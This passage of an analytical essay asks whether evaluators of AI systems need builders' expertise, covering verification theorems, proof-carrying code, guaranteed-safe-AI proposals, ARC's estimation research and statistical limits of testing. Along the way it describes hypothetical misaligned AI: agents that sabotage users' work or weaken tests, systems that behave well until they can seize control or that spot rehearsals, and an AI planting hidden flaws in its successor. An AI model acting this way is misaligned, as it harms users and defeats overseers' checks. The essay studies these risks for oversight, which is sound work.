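A critic who shares Christiano's view replied that Wentworth had shown only that checking is hard. Hidden faults in a refrigerator would count against the view that checking is easier than building only if a buyer would find it easier to build a better refrigerator than to find the faults. The reply is correct, but it doesn't help an evaluator of AI systems much. If checking a system would take her ten years and building it would take a hundred, checking is ten times easier, but she still can't finish it by the release date.

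Wentworth's refrigerator example also raises a difficulty that more effort wouldn't remove. Suppose an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best according to his own long-term values. He says he couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct. He thinks checking is easy in mathematics and physics because researchers have already found precise formulations of the things they study, and that alignment has nothing comparable yet. Christiano answered that recognising a good formulation is much easier than inventing one.

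### Choosing between experts

Someone who lacks expertise may still be able to choose well between people who have it. In his 2001 paper "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?", the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice who cannot judge a subject herself should decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He considers five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their past record.

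The novice may be unable to judge the arguments' premises, but she can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps avoiding them. This is only indirect evidence, because the first expert may just be better at debating. It would be even weaker if the first expert were an AI system that had learned to persuade people.

Counting how many experts agree can mislead her too. Suppose one expert asserts a claim H and a second expert agrees. By the usual rule of probability, the second opinion multiplies the odds that H is true by

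P(second agrees | H is true, first asserts H) / P(second agrees | H is false, first asserts H).

If the second expert is a devoted follower who would agree whether or not the claim is true, both probabilities are 1, and so is the ratio. The second opinion adds no evidence, and neither would a thousand more followers. Agreement is useful evidence only if the others would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. A thousand copies of one AI model might add very little for the same reason.

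Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but she can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. After enough correct predictions, she has good reason to trust the astronomer on claims she can't check. This counts against the view that an evaluator always needs the builder's knowledge. It helps less with an AI system that might behave well until it has a chance to seize control, because ordinary tasks don't give it that chance.

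### Ciphers

Expert knowledge can take a long time to develop, as it did in cryptography. In the discussion of Leike's plan, one participant named cryptography as a field in which people had too easily accepted informal arguments with hidden flaws. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Christiano replied that it is plainly easier to recognise a good cipher than to invent one, and easier to recognise an attack than to discover it. He thought many of the mistakes the participant had in mind involved fairly obvious gaps, which would have prompted people to look for better alternatives if labour had been cheap.

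His opponent answered by asking how much effort had gone into AES, a widely used cipher. Before anyone could design it, cryptographers had to discover the kinds of attack that a good cipher must resist, such as differential cryptanalysis, which studies how changes to a message alter its scrambled form. He guessed that acquiring this knowledge took perhaps ten times as much effort as using it to design AES. Nobody has yet proved that AES is secure. If cryptographers ever learned to recognise a secure cipher with certainty, he argued, finding one would be trivial by comparison.

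The two were partly measuring different things. Christiano was comparing the work of designing a cipher with the work of judging it, for people who already know the field. His opponent also counted the decades it took to create that knowledge. Designers and evaluators both use it, so the opponent's estimate doesn't show that an evaluator must be able to design ciphers. But it does suggest that in a young field like alignment, where nobody has yet found most of the ways a system can fail, learning what to check may be the larger part of the work.

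Expertise doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians who knew the subject well generally accepted the proof for eleven years before one of them found Kempe's honest mistake.

When nobody can prove a cipher secure, people trust it largely because skilled attackers have failed to break it. Willison (2026) quotes a remark that cryptographers are replacing older public-key methods with new ones that rest on less familiar mathematical problems, so this is an ideal time for AI to become good at attacking them. At best, according to the remark, AI's attacks will give people real confidence in those problems. Someone who relies on failed attacks doesn't need to be able to design a cipher, but does need attackers who are skilled and trying their hardest.

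### Plans that nobody can check

Yudkowsky takes a more extreme position in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin". He claims that no output of a powerful AI system could both make the world safe from dangerous AI and be simple enough for people to check before they used it. The system would know more than its evaluators about the field it was working in, so they couldn't foresee all the consequences of its plan.

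Christiano called this claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field of research and development. Physicists, for example, could confirm that general relativity explained the evidence far more easily than they could have come up with the theory. He and Yudkowsky disagree partly about what people would have to check. Yudkowsky has in mind a plan powerful enough to end the danger by itself, whereas Christiano expects AI systems to contribute pieces of research that people can examine one at a time.

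Soares asks what else could make someone about to launch a powerful system at least 50% confident that it will end the danger safely. He finds three possible grounds: the person has checked the system's plan, has seen the system succeed at many similar tasks, or understands its thinking well enough to be sure that its plan is good.

Soares expects checking the plan to fail. The plan might include long strands of DNA that supposedly code for a protein factory, and no one could confirm that this was all they did. It might also leave many decisions to depend on experiments that the system would run later. The evaluator would then have to trust the system's future judgement, which would again require understanding how it thinks. Soares doesn't think a good track record would be enough either, because he knows of no safe rehearsal for an action that powerful, and a system capable of it could probably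 tell a rehearsal from the real thing.

Understanding the system's thinking would avoid both problems. Even if an evaluator didn't know what the system was going to do, she could know how it arrived at its plan and that it had never considered harming anyone. Soares expects this approach to fail too with current methods, because developers train these systems without understanding much of what goes on inside them, though he is less sure of this failure than of the other two. On his account, an evaluator today would need more than the builder's knowledge, because the builders do not understand their systems' thinking either.

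## The view that no general check exists

The view that no single procedure can judge every AI system correctly rests mainly on theorems about computation. Each theorem has assumptions that limit how far it applies to real systems.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to properties of a program's behaviour, which depend only on the outputs it gives for each input. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property of behaviour, no procedure can decide for every program whether the program has it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as being under 100 lines long.

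Never sabotaging a user's work is a non-trivial property of behaviour, provided that someone has defined sabotage precisely. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, sets out the standard proof of Rice's theorem, which works for this property too. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program ever commits sabotage. She could then find out whether any program M halts on any input w:

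1. She takes a program B that sabotages every task.
2. She writes a new program N. Whatever task N receives, it first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then does what B would do.
3. If M halts on w, N goes on to commit sabotage. If M runs forever, N never gets past its first step, so it never sabotages anything.

The checker's verdict on N would therefore reveal whether M halts on w. No procedure can do that for every M and w, so the checker cannot exist. If a stricter definition of alignment also required useful work, a program that never finishes anything would fail it. She would then replace B with an aligned program, and N would be aligned if and only if M halts on w.

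The proof relies on strange programs like N, whose behaviour depends on an unrelated computation that may never end. An evaluator could reject N. Real AI systems also have limited memory. Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to language models in use today, because they read a limited amount of text at a time and calculate with limited precision. Leike estimates that GPT-3 has 10^10,000 possible inputs, which is a finite number, so in principle someone could try them all.

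### Finite networks

Checking a finite system can still take far too long in practice. One example is a network of ReLU units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within set bounds makes such a network break a simple rule, such as keeping its output below a limit. Unless P equals NP, no procedure can solve this problem in polynomial time for every network. Each unit can be on or off, so the number of combinations can double with every unit added.

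*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves a similar result by building an AI system out of a logical formula. For example, a coding agent could read a row of on/off switches and commit sabotage exactly when their combination makes the formula false. The agent is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for every combination. Deciding this is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems where a "no" answer can be checked quickly given the right evidence, in this case one combination that makes the formula false. With 300 switches there are about 10^90 combinations, and no known method avoids an impossibly long search on the hardest formulas.

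Yao also claims that checking remains intractable when people tolerate a failure rate of one in a billion, but the theorem does not support this. It covers only tolerances below the system's smallest possible nonzero failure rate. If all settings are equally likely, that rate is one in 2^n for n switches. A tolerance of one in a billion is below that only when there are fewer than 30 switches, and a computer can quickly try every setting of 29 switches.

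Checking is even harder for an idealised version of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that checking even simple properties of these networks can take memory that grows exponentially with their size.

Agarwal concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast (running in polynomial time) for every system. A verifier can have any two of these qualities. One that approves everything is fast and complete but not sound, and one that searches exhaustively is sound and complete but slow.

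In a small experiment, Agarwal tried a sound and fast but incomplete method on a network with 32 hidden units. Agarwal had trained the network to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs. The method calculates a range that must contain each layer's outputs, but these ranges become looser as the area being checked grows. It certified a square covering 49% of the region but not squares covering 64% or more. It may have been correct not to certify some of these larger squares, because the network was right at only 95% of the points on a test grid.

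The argument that a sound and fast verifier must be incomplete also assumes that the verifier only tries inputs and never reads the weights. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 for any number above a threshold, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Finitely many tests may fail to distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06, but anyone who can read the threshold can tell immediately whether the system is aligned.

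### Cases too complex to certify

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that some compliant behaviour would be impossible to certify even with unlimited time. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a string of a million random bits almost always has a complexity of about a million because no much shorter program can print it.

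Hasan represents a single interaction with an AI system as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy the system should follow. Hasan assumes that a substantial share of strings comply with their policies, so some compliant interactions have very high complexity. Hasan also assumes that the verifier is a fixed formal system that proves only true statements, and that a computer can list its proofs one by one.

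Suppose this system could prove, for some x, that x complies and has a complexity above 1,000,000 bits. A program could go through all the system's proofs until it found one like this, and then print that x. The program might be 1,000 bits long, plus about 20 bits to write the number 1,000,000. A program of about 1,020 bits would then print a string that was proved to need more than 1,000,000 bits, which is a contradiction. The system therefore cannot prove any such statement, although many of them are true.

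Hasan's proof shows that no fixed verifier can prove both that an interaction complies with a policy and that its complexity is above a certain level. This is weaker than Hasan's conclusion that no such verifier can certify all compliant interactions above that level. Suppose the policy tells an agent to copy its input exactly, and the agent copies a million random bits. Comparing the input and output proves that the agent complied, even if nobody can prove how complex the two strings are.

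Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each output. If the broader conclusion were correct, this remedy would fail too, because the proofs would also have to be valid in some fixed formal system. The argument is also about single interactions, while the claim that a coding agent never commits sabotage covers all of the agent's interactions.

### Gates for self-improving systems

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) studies an AI system that keeps proposing changes to its own weights. A gate accepts or rejects each change. The chance that the gate accepts the nth change is δₙ if the change is unsafe and Tₙ if it is safe. Scrivens wants the sum of all the δₙ to be finite, which limits the total risk, and the sum of all the Tₙ to be infinite, so that the system never stops improving.

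Some gates work like spam filters, sorting changes by features that tend to differ between safe and unsafe ones. Scrivens proves that a gate of this kind cannot meet both conditions if the following assumptions hold:

- The weights can vary continuously.
- Safe and unsafe changes overlap in their features and do not differ too sharply.
- The permitted risk δₙ falls at least as fast as c/n^p, for some constant c and some p greater than 1.

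The overlap means that lowering the risk also lowers the chance of accepting good changes:

Tₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β, with β between 0 and 1.

For example, if the permitted risk falls as 1/n² and β is 0.75, Tₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^1.5, so the sum of all the Tₙ is finite and the system eventually stops improving. If the permitted risk falls more slowly than the theorem assumes, a gate can sometimes meet both conditions, but it will still reject most good changes. In Scrivens's example, safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation on average, and a gate with a one-in-a-million chance of accepting each unsafe change would accept at most about 87 of every million safe ones.

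This limit does not apply to a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe. Suppose a robot's path stays at least one metre from every obstacle, and changing its settings by one unit never moves the path by more than two metres. Then any change of less than half a unit is safe. Scrivens calculates that such a gate could accept about 500,000 of a million safe changes and no unsafe ones.

The result therefore limits statistical gates, and a gate that uses proof can do better. But Scrivens's gate accepts only systems within a fixed distance of one that someone has already verified, so it cannot verify the first one. Scrivens tried it on GPT-2, an early language model, and all 50 tested changes within the permitted distance were safe. However, "safe" meant only that the model had not become much worse at predicting text, and Scrivens had estimated the permitted distance from experiments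 rather than proving it.

### Gumbau Mezquita's regress of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions, no procedure can decide for every system that rewrites its own code whether its next version will still be safe if the current one is. Rice's theorem applies because whether a rewrite preserves safety is a non-trivial property of behaviour. The owners could pause such a system and check each new version before it runs, but they would have no procedure guaranteed to work on every version.

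They might ask a second AI system to supervise the first. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this leads to an endless regress:

1. A supervisor that sees only part of the system's behaviour can miss violations elsewhere.
2. To verify all of the behaviour, the supervisor must be Turing-complete, meaning that it can run any program if it has enough time and memory.
3. The supervisor is therefore a general AI itself, and no procedure can certify that it will keep working correctly as it rewrites its own code.
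4. A third system that supervised the second would have the same problem, so any finite chain ends with a supervisor that nobody has verified.

The third step of this argument is wrong, because Turing-completeness doesn't require intelligence. Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete, and so is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few fixed rules turn squares on a grid on and off. The argument also assumes that the supervisor rewrites its own code, but its owners could choose one that doesn't. The argument therefore doesn't support the reading on which an evaluator must be as intelligent as the system she judges.

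A supervisor can also get help working out a system's behaviour. Lean's kernel, for example, can check proofs by AI systems far more capable than it is. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can stay fast and simple if the AI must supply a proof of safety before it acts, although the AI then couldn't take safe actions whose proofs were too complex. The chain of supervisors could end with a fixed program that people had examined for years. But there is still no formal statement of alignment to prove.

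### Yampolskiy's unverifiability thesis

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described a broader regress a decade earlier in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). He argues that a proof is only as trustworthy as whoever or whatever checked it, so another verifier would have to check that verifier, and so on. The chain usually ends with a single human being, whose reasoning nobody can verify. He concludes that complete certainty is impossible even in theory, for mathematics and software as well as AI. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

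This regress applies just as much to a proof that 8,053 is prime, so it doesn't show that alignment is especially hard to verify. Yampolskiy accepts that people can become more confident by putting more resources into checking, so the regress is an argument only against certainty.

About AI in particular, he argues that more capable systems are harder to predict, and so harder to verify. He quotes Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of seL4, as saying that nobody can verify the safety of a system with truly unexpected behaviour, because nobody knows what it will do. But people can sometimes verify that a system follows a rule without predicting what it will do. A programmer can prove that her chess program makes only legal moves, even if it plays much better than she does and constantly surprises her. She can do this because the rules of chess are precise enough for the program to check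 each move against them before making it, which is not true of any definition of sabotage so far.

### Großmann's moving target

Großmann argues that alignment has no stable target to verify because people's values differ, conflict and change over time. Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of an ambiguous idea such as "harm" must be incomplete.

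AI systems may also change the values people use to judge them. If programmers get used to a coding agent that weakens tests, they may stop objecting, and the same behaviour would then no longer count as sabotage.

Judging a system by its eventual consequences is also a problem because the verdict can change years later. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer in 2000 and pleased its developers. If transformers later caused severe harm, people might say that the system had been misaligned all along. He recommends fixing the target in advance and accepts that people could then, in principle, test a system against it.

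Alignment would be easier to check against a narrower target. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* proves that aligning AI with all human values is intractable, and recommends that oversight focus on the situations most important for safety. An evaluator could check the coding agent against the definition of sabotage adopted on a given date, and repeat the check when the definition changed. Großmann's first argument is therefore a good reason not to issue permanent certificates, but it doesn't rule out checking against a fixed target.

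His second argument is that complexity results like those of Katz, Yao and Agarwal rule out general guarantees even when the target is fixed. He concedes that these results are about the worst case, but replies that a general guarantee must cover that case too. He also warns that rare failures add up. An agent that commits sabotage once in a million tasks would do so about ten times a day if it performed ten million tasks daily.

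### Checking one particular system

The main reply is that an evaluator has to judge one particular AI system, not every possible one, and its builder may want her to be able to check it. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but people can still prove things about individual programs. For any one system, either a program that prints "aligned" or one that prints "not aligned" gives the correct answer. The evaluator has to find out which, and Rice's theorem does not settle whether she can. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question.

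Likewise, the complexity results show that some networks are hard to check, but others may be easy. Agarwal notes that exact methods are practical for moderate-sized networks, such as those in embedded controllers. A builder can also supply evidence or choose a restricted design that makes proof easier.

Yao answers that highly capable systems look for unusual situations they can exploit, so people cannot dismiss the worst case as unlikely. This is a good reason to worry about the worst inputs for a particular system. But the complexity theorems are about the systems that are hardest to check, and an agent that searches for loopholes isn't necessarily one of them.

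The reply is much weaker if the builder doesn't want the system checked. A builder can use cryptography to plant some flaws that nobody can find efficiently, even with access to the weights, as a theorem in Yao's paper illustrates. A misaligned AI system that helped build its successor might have a reason to plant such flaws.

The theorems still imply that no regulator can guarantee a correct and timely verdict on every system that anyone might submit. It will have to refuse some aligned systems, approve some misaligned ones, or leave some cases undecided. If it refuses whenever it is unsure, builders will have to provide better evidence. But these limits apply to AI companies as well as to outsiders, so they are no reason to think that only a builder can be an evaluator.

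An evaluator also cannot avoid the worst case by measuring average performance. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a 99.9% score on a benchmark is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because a safety claim has to rule out such failures.

The reply also doesn't show that anyone can verify the systems people use today. Developers train leading models to perform well, generally without trying to make proofs about them easier. Nobody has proved that any of these models is aligned, and the theorems don't settle whether anyone could.

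## The view that systems should be built to be checkable

People who hold this view want the evaluator to publish her requirements in advance and builders to supply evidence that their systems meet them, instead of leaving her to work out whether a finished system is aligned. The maker of a huge semiprime can supply similar evidence by revealing its two factors. In the 1990s computer scientists found a way to provide such evidence for software.

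### Proof-carrying code

An operating system sometimes has to run a stranger's code inside its own core, where one bad instruction could corrupt everything else. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, described a way to do this without trusting the stranger:

1. The designers of the operating system publish a safety policy, which defines exactly what code may do.
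2. The programmer writes some code. A procedure in the policy turns it into a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy.
3. The programmer proves the statement and sends the proof along with the code.
4. The operating system works out the statement again from the code it has received. It runs the code only if the proof is a valid proof of that statement.

In one of their examples, the system keeps a tag and a piece of data for each user. A user's code may read both, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. Suppose the code reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise changes the data. The statement to prove is that the code may read the tag and, if the tag is not zero, may change the data. This follows immediately from the policy. If the programmer had forgotten to test for zero, the statement would be that the code may change the data whatever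 the tag is, which has no valid proof.

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, which are small programs that pick out certain messages from a network. Checking each proof took one to three milliseconds and had to happen only once. Tampering doesn't help an attacker, because the altered code either fails the check or still obeys the policy. Necula explained in *Proof-Carrying Code* that users have to trust only a simple checker and the soundness of their own policy.

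The hard part was producing the proofs. Necula and Lee automated this for their packet filters, which had no loops, but no method can produce a proof for every program. AI systems that write machine-checked mathematics have made producing proofs much less of an obstacle. The policy is a more lasting limit, because a proof covers only what the policy states. A filter proven never to touch forbidden memory can still pick out the wrong messages.

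### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want similar evidence for AI systems that act in the physical world. They would require developers of sufficiently risky systems to show that those systems are safe, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already must. They also cite the example of bridges, reporting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and that a better theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

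A proof about memory needs only a description of the computer, but a proof about harm also needs a description of the world. Their proposal therefore has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what people are unsure about.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing how well the system meets the specification according to the world model.

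Suppose a neural network controls the outlet of a town's water tank, which holds 100 units. Every hour the network reads the water level and chooses how much to release. In the world model, rain adds between 0 and 5 units an hour:

new level = old level + rain − release.

The specification is that the level never goes above 100. To make this easy to check, the builder shows that the network always releases at least 5 units when the level is above 95. If the level is 95 or lower, an hour of rain can raise it to 100 at most. Above 95, the release cancels out the rain, so the level can't rise. A tank that starts at or below 100 will therefore never overflow. The verifier only has to check the network for levels between 95 and 100, and nobody needs to understand how the network works. If the network broke the rule, the builder could add a simple backup device that took over above 95.

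The guarantee is only as good as the world model, since a storm might bring 8 units in an hour. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in 10,000 per hour, the tank is guaranteed at least a 99.8% chance of getting through a day without overflowing, but only a 42% chance of getting through a year.

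The specification can also leave something out. A network that kept the tank empty would meet the specification but leave the town without water. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm may work well in ordinary situations and fail when a powerful system optimises for it, so a specification may need to be very accurate.

They describe weaker and stronger versions of each part. A world model could be a learned simulator that nobody can interpret, a set of causal models that experts have audited, or a model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. Human behaviour is hard to predict, so they suggest allowing for a range of possible actions and requiring the system to be safe whatever people do, as the tank example does with rain. If the verifier produces a formal proof, people need to understand only the program that checks it, as with Lean.

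One critic objected that a model able to predict harm would have to be about as intelligent as the AI system itself. A defender of the proposal replied that this depends on the specification. People can prove that a cryptographic protocol is secure, under certain assumptions, without modeling everyone who uses it. Proving that an AI system never copies itself to another computer might not require a very detailed model either. The reply is convincing for narrow rules like these, but not for a specification that covers every kind of harm.

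### ARIA's programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first, set out to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build support for letting powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that verified its actions. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams across the UK were to work on methods for producing such guarantees as of April 2025.

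ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) then announced that the programme had dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for this work, because Dalrymple expected ordinary leading models to have many of the necessary abilities soon. The programme would put more effort into tools for writing and checking proofs. Its website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, reports that it also cancelled a planned funding round for projects on physical systems, though existing projects would continue. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director. In the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that the programme also changed because international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

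There is already good evidence that formal verification can protect software. In an earlier American defence programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA hopes that AI will make such work much cheaper, and Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as a demonstration. But the firewall would be safe to use even if the AI system that wrote it were misaligned, so producing one would not show that the system is aligned.

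### Proofs about the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody will soon have strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof didn't cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor in the computer. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

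Biology is much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, an AI system that verifies that the risk from a DNA sequence is below some limit. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading research team simulated a single cell, chosen for its simplicity, for 20 minutes. Even with a perfect model, researchers would need detailed measurements to start from, and mapping a millionth of one human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that nobody knows what much of the RNA in the human body does.

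Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a DNA machine could refuse to make any sequence without a digital signature from an approving authority, so it wouldn't need to predict harm. The proof would only have to show that nobody could get around this check. He also pointed out that people can prove limits on a system's behaviour without simulating it. For example, the energy of a weight on a frictionless spring stays constant, which limits how far the weight can swing. The proof about the water tank likewise doesn't predict the weather.

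Omohundro's reply is to prove something narrower. People would still have to decide which sequences to approve. He accepts that they often can't tell, and in those cases he would refuse permission.

Omohundro used bridges to argue that engineers' models are much better than Dickson suggests. Engineers have design rules that produce reliable bridges, and an AI system could prove that its design follows them. A critic replied that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could look for a design that follows every rule and still fails. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would probably not be enough against powerful adversaries, and he wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries.

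Another commenter doubted that anyone could write the specification for such a proof, even for software. A program might send a series of ordinary requests to a database on the internet and trigger an unknown bug. To prove that the program was harmless, someone would have to describe every other system it might affect and every way it might damage them. This objection is more serious than the difficulty of simulating a cell, because it applies even where people can simulate everything perfectly. It also applies to the coding agent, whose patches may run alongside software that its maker has never seen.

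Dickson expected AI to help with proofs long before it could help much with models and specifications. Mathematical work in 2026 has confirmed that AI can help with proofs.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Builders might also make a trained network checkable by turning what it has learned into ordinary code. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. His team automatically extracted its algorithm as a Python program and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and nobody has done it for a leading model.

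The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, which Paul Christiano founded, is trying to get an estimate instead of a proof. It wants to calculate from a model's weights how often the model would fail catastrophically. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, describes the plan:

1. Watch the model during training and record new structure as it appears in the weights.
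2. Use that record to improve a procedure for estimating how the model behaves.
3. Combine the procedure with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimate the chance of a catastrophe.
4. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

Suppose the coding agent commits sabotage only when three signals inside it are all on. An evaluator calculates that each is on in one task in 1,000. If the signals are independent, the agent will commit sabotage in about one task in a billion, and she can work this out without seeing it happen. But if the first signal switches on the other two, the true rate is one in 1,000. Her estimate is useful only if it accounts for such connections, which is why ARC wants a record of the structure that training adds.

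ARC calls an estimate of this kind "mechanistic", though it has no exact definition of the word. Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, suppose someone wants to know what share of the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. She checks 100 of them, and 60 do. Extrapolating from the sample would give an estimate of 60%. A mechanistic estimate could start from a mathematical reason to expect about half and correct only for the 100 numbers she checked. It would therefore stay very close to 50%, which is about right.

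If the starting assumption is wrong, the mechanistic estimate can be badly wrong too. ARC hopes that whenever this happens, there is a reason that someone can find and add to the calculation.

ARC conjectures that for every network design, some mechanistic procedure estimates a network's average output at least as well as sampling (running the network on many random inputs), when performance is averaged over networks with random weights. For multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, ARC has found a procedure that is more efficient than sampling. It starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates statistics, such as the average and spread, for the activity in each layer in turn.

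This is real progress, but only on random networks, and training is what might make a network dangerous. ARC's researcher says that the group does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, or on defining what counts as good behaviour. The procedure needs that definition to estimate the risk of catastrophe. The last step of the plan, training a model to lower the estimate, could also teach it to exploit the procedure's mistakes.

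ARC thinks it has to watch the training because the finished weights may not reveal enough about the model. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. In the worst case, a model's weights would be like that, and inspecting them would reveal no more than running the model. Someone who had watched the structure form during training might still be able to describe it.

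### Judging the specification and the world model

These proposals move most of the work to the builder, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the specification and the world model are good enough. Ammann expects this question to become the main one people have to examine carefully as AI takes over the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues see an advantage for outsiders, because regulators and the public can challenge assumptions that developers have had to write down.

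For the water tank, the evaluator needs to know how hard it can rain and how much water the town uses. A hydrologist could tell her this without knowing how to train a neural network. For a system with wider powers, she would also need to know how capable systems exploit gaps in a specification, which is a large part of knowing how to build an aligned one. Her task requires some of the builder's know-how, and more of it as the system's powers grow.

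An evaluator doesn't need to be as intelligent as the system to check a proof, but she might need to be to judge a world model that AI had written about a subject she didn't understand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also criticise specifications and find cases where two of them conflict. This would help if the evaluator could recognise a bad result when shown one, as Christiano expects people often can. Comparing two specifications would not reveal a danger that both omitted.

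An evaluator doesn't need the money to train a leading model, but she needs some of the builder's access. Dickson points out that a valid proof is useless to a customer who can't tell whether it describes the machine in front of her. If a chatbot runs on a company's servers, she can't see the machine at all. Ammann lists confirming that the proof matches the machine as an open problem, and Dickson thinks it would take continuous physical inspections. ARC's method would require even more access, because the finished weights wouldn't be enough. The evaluator would also have to watch the training or have good reason to trust the builder's record of it.

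## How much can a finite set of tests show?

Nobody can yet prove that a leading AI model is aligned, so evaluators rely mostly on tests. Suppose an evaluator gives the coding agent 10,000 tasks, picked at random from the tasks that users will give it, and finds no sabotage. She can then calculate an upper limit on how often the agent might still commit sabotage.

### The limit from a clean record

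Let p be the chance that the agent commits sabotage in a randomly chosen task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all n tests come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator wants the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with her clean record. By convention, she rules out any p that would have given her such a record less than 5% of the time, so she solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the answer is

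p ≈ 3/n.

She can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. This means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, at least 95% of evaluators who ran the same number of tests would have seen a failure. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that would also depend on what she had reason to believe before the tests.

For 10,000 clean tests, the limit is three failures in 10,000 tasks. An agent with that failure rate would commit sabotage about 300,000 times in a billion tasks. To support the maker's claim that sabotage occurs in fewer than one task in a million, the evaluator would need about three million clean tests.

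The evaluator doesn't need to know how the agent works or how to build one, but she needs to recognise sabotage. If she notices only one case in ten, the limit rises to 30/n.

The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose her tasks represent 99% of what users do, but none covers the other 1%, such as week-long jobs on a company's live servers. Her 10,000 clean tests provide no evidence about that 1%, and the agent could sabotage every one of those jobs. The upper limit on the overall failure rate is then about 1%, or ten million failures in a billion uses, and more tests of the same kind would barely lower it.

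### Reliability that testing cannot confirm

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that civil aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

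They ask what an observer should expect after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. If she had no prior opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

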